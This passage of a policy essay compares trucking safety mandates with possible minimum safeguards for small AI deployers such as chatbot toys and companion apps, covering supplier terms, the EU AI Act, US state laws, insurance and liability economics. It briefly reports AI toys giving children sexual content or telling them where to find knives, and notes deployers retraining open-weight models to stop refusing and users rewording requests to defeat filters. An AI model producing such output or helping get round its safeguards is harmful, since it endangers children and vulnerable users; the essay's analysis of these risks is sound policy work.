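A supplier can read a conversation but often can't tell its context. A log doesn't show whether a dentist approved a reply before the patient saw it, and it may not show that the user is five years old. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker only after PIRG published its tests.

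Outside testers therefore matter, but OpenAI's ban on using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" could discourage some of them. A group that buys a toy and talks to it isn't OpenAI's customer, but one that signs up as a developer and builds its own imitation teddy bear, as PIRG did, is a customer and might be breaking the rule.

The suppliers' main penalty is to cut off access, which may not be much of a deterrent. FoloToy, for example, had Kumma back on sale in less than two weeks. Suppose an app makes a profit of $2,000 a month, $500 of it from skipping a safety check. If a suspension costs the company two weeks of profit, about $1,000, the supplier would have to suspend it every two months to make skipping the check unprofitable. A longer suspension would deter more, but only if the company couldn't switch to another supplier.

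Suppliers also have limited reason to investigate small customers. If a customer brings in $200 a month and an investigator costs $100 an hour, a two-hour review uses up a month's revenue. Automated monitoring is much cheaper, so I expect suppliers to enforce the rules that software can check and mostly neglect the rest.

### Open-weight models

A deployer can avoid these contracts by using an open-weight model. The model's supplier publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented computers. The supplier can't see the conversations, turn on a filter or cut off access. The deployer can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. The licence may forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the supplier would have to learn about a breach and then sue.

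Running a model this way takes more skill than opening an account, so many small deployers will prefer to pay a company to host the model for them. The host can set its own minimum safeguards. Microsoft, for example, applies default filters to many models in its catalogue, though not to every type. A deployer that dislikes those filters can look for a host with looser requirements.

Open-weight models can also make safeguards cheaper. In March 2026 OpenAI published teen safety policies, written as prompts for an open-weight model that checks text. They cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic role-play. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI intends them as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety. A developer that runs its own model can use them too, but nobody will require it to.

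### The EU's duties for deployers

The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than I do. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a company that commissions an AI system and sells it under its own name is a "provider". The three-person dental chatbot company would therefore be a provider, and the dental practice using its chatbot would be the deployer. Providers have heavier duties, so a small company that only adds a brand and some instructions to another firm's model could have more obligations than it expects.

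The Act's main duties for deployers are in Article 26, which covers only "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer of one of these systems must

- follow the provider's instructions for use,
- give competent people the job of overseeing the system, and support them,
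- monitor the system, and stop using it and warn others if it poses a risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), and
- keep logs for at least six months, as INNOQ's *Article 26* summarises.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers before using such a system on them, and requires public bodies to register it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the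 first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the rest.

Other parts of the Act already apply to small firms. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The 2026 amendments also banned some uses of AI, including making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

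An open-source licence doesn't remove these duties. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or are subject to transparency duties. A companion app that runs an open-weight model would still have to disclose that it is AI.

The amendments simplify some obligations for smaller organisations. The Act already set lower maximum fines for small firms. The maximum for breaking Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A firm with a turnover of €600,000 therefore faces a fine of at most €18,000, which may be less than a year of part-time human oversight would cost. Authorities can also order a firm to stop using a system, and that threat probably matters more to a small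 firm than the fine.

### US state laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the few American laws that sets specific safeguards for small AI products. It covers companion chatbots, and it has no exemption for small companies. As enacted, it requires an operator to

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise,
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service,
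- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

The law would probably not cover the dental chatbot, because it excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service. It could cover a talking toy that forms a relationship with a child, although it also excludes simple voice assistants.

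People injured by a violation can sue the operator for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal costs. The fixed amount helps when real harm is hard to measure in money, such as a child's exposure to sexual content. If 500 users each proved one violation, the operator would owe at least $500,000, enough to bankrupt many small companies. But the threat of a suit is less of a deterrent to a company with too few assets to pay a judgment, and lawyers have less reason to sue one.

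The duties to protect minors also depend on what the operator knows. A company that never asks users' ages may be able to say it didn't know they were children. An age check could therefore increase a company's duties as well as its costs.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bind much larger companies. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers, which build the most powerful models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

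Small deployers have no duties under these three laws. They might benefit indirectly from better-tested models, but the laws mainly address catastrophes. California's framework requirement concerns risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer could meet every requirement even if a company's toy used its model and told children where to find knives.

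Colorado tried to regulate deployers more broadly with a 2024 law covering AI that plays a large part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year. Those with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from both duties if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, before any of its duties applied.

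Colorado's exemption made sense for paperwork that costs about the same for companies of any size. If an assessment costs $20,000, it adds $2 per user for a company with 10,000 users and 2 cents per user for one with a million. But a biased hiring tool does the same harm to each applicant whether a small or large company uses it.

### Insurance

Unlike trucking companies, AI deployers have no federal insurance minimum. Insurers can also exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies, using optional clauses introduced in January 2026 by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. A small company that buys an ordinary business policy might not notice that its policy has this exclusion until someone sues.

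If an insurer excludes AI from a policy, a company that was already judgment-proof has less incentive to take care, because care can no longer lower its premium. A policy that covers AI but charges every deployer the same premium doesn't reward safety either.

A few insurers offer policies that depend on meeting a safety standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, created a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Auditors check a company's safeguards against the standard, and the results help insurers decide what to cover when they can't otherwise see how careful a customer is. But the companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than average, and many of them sell to large businesses that ask for proof of safety, unlike the maker of a $99 AI teddy bear.

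### App stores and retailers

App stores are more like truck regulators that test a vehicle before sale. Apple reviews apps before listing them and requires developers to get users' permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output in the app, and it holds developers responsible for preventing their apps from generating content that its other policies ban.

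Review before launch works less well for AI apps than for truck brakes, which are installed at the factory. A developer can change an app's model or its instructions on a server without changing the interface, so the app store's reviewers may never see the change. User reports could reveal a problem later, but a lonely teenager who enjoys an unsafe conversation is unlikely to report it.

Amazon's new approval requirement for AI toys and Walmart's certification rules give retailers similar power over products that aren't sold in app stores. These rules can affect a small company more quickly than a lawsuit, because a company that loses a large retailer loses those sales immediately. But they cover only what the retailer sells. A company that sells chatbots directly to dental practices doesn't need Amazon, Apple or Google Play, and a companion app can run in a web browser.

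## What the cases show about designing minimum safeguards

Small trucking companies bought cameras without a mandate but mostly went without automatic emergency braking (AEB). Lack of money can't fully explain the difference, because the companies would have paid for both from the same budget. The table compares the main cases.

| Feature | Who pays | Who benefits | Adoption | Who has the duty | Who checks | Effect on safety |
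|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiters | Carrier, almost nothing | Carrier (fuel), other road users | Voluntary in the US | Nobody in the US | Nobody | Milder crashes; effect on their number uncertain |
| Road-facing cameras | Carrier | Carrier, in disputes | Voluntary | Nobody | Some insurers | Unknown |
| Antilock brakes, 1975 rule | Truck buyer | Driver, other road users | Required | Truck maker | NHTSA, barely | Brakes often failed |
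| Antilock brakes, 1995 rule | Truck buyer | Driver, other road users | Required | Truck maker | Track tests, roadside inspectors | About 3% fewer crashes |
| Electronic stability control | Truck buyer | Driver, other road users | Partly voluntary, then required | Truck maker | Track tests | Forecasts only |
| AEB on cars | Car buyer | Buyer, other road users | Voluntary pledge | Carmaker, from 2029 or later | IIHS | Better systems; the pledge's own effect unclear |
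| AEB on the heaviest trucks | Truck buyer | Mostly people in other vehicles | Standard on most models | Nobody yet | No required test | Probably fewer rear-end crashes |
| Electronic logging devices (ELDs) | Carrier | Other road users, in theory | Some large carriers chose them; then required | Carrier | Suppliers certify themselves; roadside inspectors | Fewer hours violations, no clear fall in crashes |
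| Liability insurance | Carrier | Crash victims | Required | Carrier | Regulators, brokers | Unknown |
| Safeguards in AI toys | Toy company | Children | Voluntary at some companies | Toy company, under its supplier's terms | Consumer groups, after sale | Some toys improved |
| Crisis safeguards in companion apps | App company | Users at risk | Required in California | App company | Injured users, by suing | Unknown |

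Researchers have compared crashes before and after a federal rule for only two of these features, antilock brakes and ELDs. Both did less than the regulator had predicted. An AI safeguard is therefore a poor candidate for a mandate if it is worth its cost only when it works as well as its designers expect.

### When small firms adopt a feature unasked

A market of small firms tends to adopt a safety feature without a mandate if the feature saves or earns its owner money, if manufacturers include it as standard, or if an insurer or customer demands it and can check for it. Each condition has at least one case that fits it poorly.

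Speed limiters and cameras spread because they save their owners money. Many owner-operators did not want ELDs, even though FMCSA expected the devices to save more in paperwork than they cost. DiGiacomo (2017) told a House small business committee that many would get no return from a device they didn't want or need. The price of the device was the smaller part of the cost, because an accurate log also stops a driver from working extra hours. For a safety feature to spread because it saves money, the savings have to exceed all its costs to the owner, including earnings lost from anything it prevents the owner from doing.

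AEB probably saves the carrier and its insurer money on average, yet few small carriers chose it. A carrier with one truck would almost never see the return. Small AI deployers are in the same position. A toy company can lower next month's bill by shortening its toy's memory, while adding a crisis safeguard protects it against a lawsuit that will probably never come.

Most of the heaviest new trucks have automatic emergency braking because it comes as standard equipment. But every new truck in 1975 had antilock brakes too, and Greyhound disconnected the ones on its new buses as soon as they arrived. A default works only if the feature works and the buyer has little reason to remove it. The maker also needs a reason to choose the safer default. Truck makers had a reason because large fleets that feared lawsuits were among their customers, but some AI suppliers' customers may prefer fewer restrictions,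 and Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default.

C.H. Robinson requires carriers to have $1 million of insurance, which is easy to verify because a carrier either has the policy or doesn't. Insurers could also have easily checked whether a truck had a collision warning system, but they gave no discount for one. Amazon had the power to demand safer toys, yet it removed Miko's robot along with toys that had done much worse. Being able to check is not enough if the insurer or retailer gains little from telling good products from bad ones.

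Curio's toy rocket doesn't fit any of these conditions well. Curio added safeguards before PIRG tested the toy, although parents had no practical way to compare it with a less careful rival. Some small companies will evidently take precautions that nobody can verify, perhaps because they fear a scandal or because their owners care about children. A minimum standard would change little for these companies, but it would matter for companies like Alilo, whose toy rabbit was still sexually explicit a year after the company promised a review.

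### Where trucks are a poor guide to AI

A rule for new trucks takes years to reach most of the fleet. An AI rule could take full effect much sooner because a chatbot company can change its product for all users in an afternoon, but the company can undo the change just as quickly. One stability control test can cover thousands of similar trucks for years. If a deployer changes its chatbot twice a month and each test costs $10,000, however, testing every version would cost $240,000 a year. Regulators would have to rely on cheaper automated tests or require a full test only after a major change, such as a new model.

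Truck drivers who complain about false braking still have to deliver the load, whereas a subscriber who dislikes an AI service's filter can cancel. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a user in danger, and a filter catches 90% of these but also interrupts 1% of harmless messages. It would interrupt about 111 harmless messages for every dangerous one it caught. A deployer that turned this filter off would be responding to a real problem, even if the filter cost almost nothing to run.

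The government records every serious crash, so researchers could find out that ELDs had not clearly reduced crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people harmed by chatbots, so an AI rule could fail in the same way and it might be years before anyone noticed. Chatbots do leave a transcript, which most crashes don't, but researchers can use it only if the company keeps it and the law lets them see it.

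Carriers can avoid the ELD mandate by running trucks from before model year 2000. Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* suggests studying whether some of them do, and notes that old trucks are less reliable and burn more fuel. An AI deployer that switches to a less restricted model may give up much less than a carrier that runs old trucks. FoloToy put its teddy bear back on sale in under two weeks, apparently with a different model.

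**Deliberate attacks.** Other drivers rarely try to make a truck's brakes fail, but some users work hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards. If a filter blocks 99% of forbidden requests, a user who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. So a filter could pass a fixed list of test questions and still be easy to defeat.

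Electronic logging devices are a better guide to AI safeguards than brakes are, because they depend on software that a supplier can change remotely and some of their users want them to fail.

### Rules or lawsuits?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with safety rules on four points: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

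Small AI deployers may be unable to pay damages in full, which clearly favours rules over liability. Rules are also favoured because some harms may never lead to a suit. A family may never learn that a chatbot contributed to a death, or may be unable to prove it. The cost of running the system favours liability, because a court examines a company's behaviour only after someone is hurt, while an inspector has to examine careful and careless companies alike. Shavell (2012) argues that courts can therefore look at each case in more detail.

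A deployer knows its own product and users better than a regulator does. But a ten-person deployer that has never seen a serious incident may underestimate the danger, and a regulator that collects incident reports from hundreds of products might judge it more accurately.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows how these factors interact. The regulator knows the average harm an accident would cause but not each firm's own figure, so it sets the same standard for every firm. Each firm knows the harm it would cause but cares only about what it expects to pay. A firm that would cause harm *h*, has assets *y*, and faces a probability *q* of being sued therefore acts as if the harm were *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*.

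A numerical example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose half of all deployers would cause $1 million of harm in an accident and the other half $7 million. A deployer that spends *x* dollars a year on care has a 1/*x* chance of an accident, and victims sue 64% of the time. The best spending is $1,000 for the low-risk deployers and about $2,650 for the high-risk ones. The table gives the average yearly cost of care plus harm per deployer:

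| | Best single standard, no liability | Liability only | Liability plus the best standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers that can pay in full | $4,000 | $3,737 | $3,712 |
| Deployers with $250,000 | $4,000 | $10,400 | $4,000 |

Without liability, the best standard requires $2,000 of care, which is too much for low-risk deployers and too little for high-risk ones. If deployers can pay damages, liability leads the high-risk ones to spend about $2,117 even without a standard. The regulator can then lower the standard to $1,000, which affects only the low-risk deployers. If deployers have just $250,000, liability leads them to spend only $400, so the standard determines how much they spend and should stay at $2,000.

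So the minimum standard should be higher for judgment-proof deployers than for large companies with the same risks. Politicians usually do the opposite and exempt small firms. But the example assumes that regulators can see how much care a firm takes, which is hard with a chatbot.

Companies that meet a standard may also want protection from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes and that the risk of an unpredictable verdict discourages useful businesses from starting. They conclude that compliance should sometimes reduce a firm's penalties and sometimes rule out liability. This argument is reasonable for brokers that hire carriers with good records. It is weaker for chatbots, because if compliance ruled out liability, nobody would have a legal reason to fix an important danger that the standard missed.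 Reducing penalties for compliant deployers seems safer than abolishing them.

### Supplier, deployer or both?

Laufer and colleagues warn that rules for suppliers alone could give a "free pass" to deployers that profit from risky uses, while rules for deployers alone could burden small companies and miss the firms with the most influence. In one of their simulations, a supplier serves three deployers. A safety floor of 1.2 on the deployers alone makes two of the three products less safe than with no rule. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the supplier avoids this.

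Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards don't backfire in this way. In the same model, though, a standard for suppliers makes products safer only if it exceeds the safety level that deployers would target on their own. Judgment-proof deployers target a low level, so a minimum standard for suppliers is more likely to make products safer in their market.

The practical argument for dividing the duties is that the supplier and the deployer can see and control different things. The supplier can train the model and run filters for thousands of customers, but it often doesn't know a user's age or situation. The deployer can find out, and it also writes the instructions that make a general model act as a girlfriend or a teddy bear.

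Regulators could also make suppliers liable for deployers' accidents. Shavell discusses this kind of liability in the 2005 article on insurance requirements, with examples such as a general contractor that pays for harm done by a small company on its project. The contractor will insist on more care if it can observe how careful the small company is, but otherwise the liability does not directly improve care. A supplier that had to pay for every customer's accidents might refuse small customers, as freight brokers have dropped small carriers.

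### Presence or performance?

Rules that require a feature to be present are the easiest to enforce. An inspector can see whether a truck has an ELD, for example. But according to JD Supra's *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process*, the federal rule requires a carrier only to use a device on FMCSA's list, whether or not it meets FMCSA's standards. If a similar AI rule required a "content filter", a deployer could comply with one that blocks almost nothing.

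A performance standard avoids this by testing results. The car standard for AEB doesn't say how a system should detect a pedestrian, so carmakers can choose the best method. The risk is that the regulator asks for more than companies can deliver. The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, explained the proposed delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

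Performance is also harder to define for a conversation than for a truck's brakes. Testers can agree in advance that an AI teddy bear shouldn't tell a child where to find knives. Agreeing on how affectionate a companion chatbot may be before it harms a lonely user is much harder. A sensible rule would set performance tests for a short list of clear failures, such as encouraging suicide, and require simpler features, such as a way to report a bad reply. It would leave the disputed questions to research until someone can measure the harm.

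### Self-certification or outside testing?

The ELD mandate is a strong argument against letting suppliers certify their own products. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes a carrier, Triton, whose records listed a driver and a co-driver with the same licence number. The co-driver's account stayed active after that person had supposedly left the company. In the days after a crash, Triton changed the co-driver's licence details before sending the data to FMCSA. Triton's ELD supplier had certified its own product and was on the government's list.

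Independent laboratory testing might not have prevented this, since the carrier was entering false information into a device that may have been working properly. Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that the American Trucking Associations wants more than a test before sale. The association makes six recommendations and believes FMCSA could adopt three of them fairly quickly without new regulations.

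Self-certification is cheap, and a new company doesn't have to wait months for a laboratory. It works fairly well if someone else checks the product later and the penalty for lying is serious. PIRG checked toys this way by buying them and talking to them. A regulator could do the same for chatbots, using ordinary accounts and without warning the deployer. If it tested 10% of products at random each year, a deployer whose product never met the standard would still have a 59% chance of going five years without a test. The regulator should therefore test popular products and past offenders more often.

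### Should small firms be exempt?

Some safety costs are the same for a company of any size, so they burden the smallest companies most. Large companies may support a rule because it hurts smaller competitors. DiGiacomo accused large carriers of backing the ELD mandate for this reason.

But in a market like trucking, an exemption for small firms would cover nearly every company. A crash does victims just as much harm when the truck belongs to a small company, and they are less likely to receive full compensation. An exemption also gives companies a reason to stay below the size threshold or split themselves up.

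The number of employees is a particularly bad threshold for AI, because ten people can run a chatbot with a million users, whereas a carrier needs more drivers to run more trucks. A threshold based on the number of users would be better. Regulators could also exempt small deployers from reports and formal risk assessments while still requiring the safeguards, or give them more time to comply, as NHTSA does for small carmakers.

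### Required insurance

Requiring insurance would make a deployer pay for more of the harm it might do. In Shavell's 2005 example, someone with $100,000 of assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is only $1,000. Buying $500,000 of cover costs $5,000, which discourages people from starting a dangerous activity that isn't worth the risk.

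The same article explains how insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer can't see what they do. Suppose a firm has $50,000, could cause $100,000 of harm, and can spend $2,490 to cut the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, this precaution saves the firm $2,500 in expected liability, so it is just worth taking. If the law requires the firm to insure the harm it couldn't pay for itself, it pays a premium of about $8,800 and has about $41,200 left to lose. The precaution would then save it only about $2,060, so the firm no longer takes it.

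Shavell adds that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay more for a safer product. This objection is weaker for companion apps, because a teenager choosing a chatbot is unlikely to understand the risk.

Regulators could also ban firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that this can be the best policy if a firm's care affects how bad an accident is, rather than how likely it is. For chatbots, a ban would be drastic because it would close many harmless products along with the dangerous ones. Regulators should wait to require insurance until insurers can judge a deployer's safeguards, perhaps from the results of outside tests.

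### How fast to phase a rule in

The 1975 antilock brake rule is a good argument for requiring equipment only once it works, but the delays to the AEB rules suggest that regulators can wait too long.

A rule can also take effect before regulators enforce it strictly. According to MHL News, the worst hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the ELD mandate began and by more than 50% once FMCSA enforced it strictly. Much of the improvement therefore came while penalties were still light.

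AI deployers can move faster than truck makers when the safeguard already exists. FMCSA revoked nine electronic logging devices in February 2026 and gave carriers until 14 April to replace them, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes nine ELDs; carriers have 60 days to replace noncompliant devices* (2026). If a one-truck carrier can replace a device in 60 days, a chatbot company can probably turn on an existing filter in the same time. But a new test for emotional dependence would need a trial of a year or more, because a bad test could make products worse.

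### A proposal for a ten-person companion app

Suppose a ten-person company sells a companion chatbot to 20,000 subscribers at $10 a month. Its revenue is $2.4 million a year and its profit is $120,000, a 5% margin. Each employee costs $150,000 a year, and the company rents its model from a supplier for $2.50 a month per subscriber.

The table sets out a possible set of minimum safeguards. The costs are guesses, meant to show how the burden would fall.

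| Duty | Who has it | Yearly cost to the company | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep self-harm and sexual-content filters on by default | Whoever runs the model | $12,000 in higher fees (5 cents a month per subscriber) | The company secretly runs its own model without them |
| Stop role-play and offer a crisis line when a user seems suicidal | Deployer | $6,000 for two weeks of engineering, plus $18,000 in lost profit if 200 subscribers leave | False alarms; users learn which words to avoid |
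| Check the ages of new users | Deployer | $20,000 for 40,000 sign-ups at 50 cents each | Children use an adult's account |
| Pass an outside test at launch and after each change of model | Deployer, with a tester that the regulator picks | $20,000 for two tests | The company prepares for the test, then changes its instructions |
| Record serious incidents and report them | Deployer; supplier reports what it detects | $15,000 for half a day of work a week | The company avoids looking for incidents |
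| Carry $1 million of liability insurance, once insurers can judge safeguards | Deployer | $10,000 | The insurer charges careful and careless companies the same |

The total is $101,000 a year, or 84% of the company's profit, so a company that took on these costs alone would be in trouble. But they come to only 42 cents a month per subscriber. If every rival had to take on the same costs, the company could recover most of the money by charging about $10.42 a month. Subscribers would pay slightly more, and some would leave for an illegal or foreign app that charged $10.

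These safeguards would cost a smaller company much more per subscriber, because about $51,000 of the cost doesn't depend on the number of users. A rival with 2,000 subscribers would pay about $2.33 a month for each, more than five times as much. If the government paid for the outside tests, this would fall to $1.50. Tsoy also finds that subsidies can increase safety work without reducing firms' profits, though taxpayers have to fund them.

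If a serious harm costs $5 million, the safeguards would have to prevent one about every 50 years at this company to be worth $101,000 a year. That is equivalent to preventing one a year for every million users. Nobody knows whether companion apps cause that much harm or whether these measures would prevent it. The incident reports would help answer both questions, so the regulator should start them first, together with the filters and the crisis procedure. The outside test could begin as a trial with no penalties, and the regulator could drop it if it didn't predict which apps had more incidents.

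The filter duty falls on whoever runs the model so that a company can't escape it by switching to an open-weight model. If this company downloaded such a model and ran it on rented computers, it would have to provide the filters itself. But it would save $12,000 a year by leaving them out, and no supplier would be checking whether it had.

Fines alone probably wouldn't stop this company from cheating. Ignoring all the duties would save it up to $101,000 a year. If the regulator caught one cheat in five each year, the fine would have to exceed $505,000, more than four years of profit. The regulator would therefore need the power to make suppliers and app stores cut off a product until it passed the test. That would work on a company that rents its model and sells through Apple or Google, but if a company runs its own model and sells from its own website, the regulator could only fine it, and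 the company might not be able to pay.
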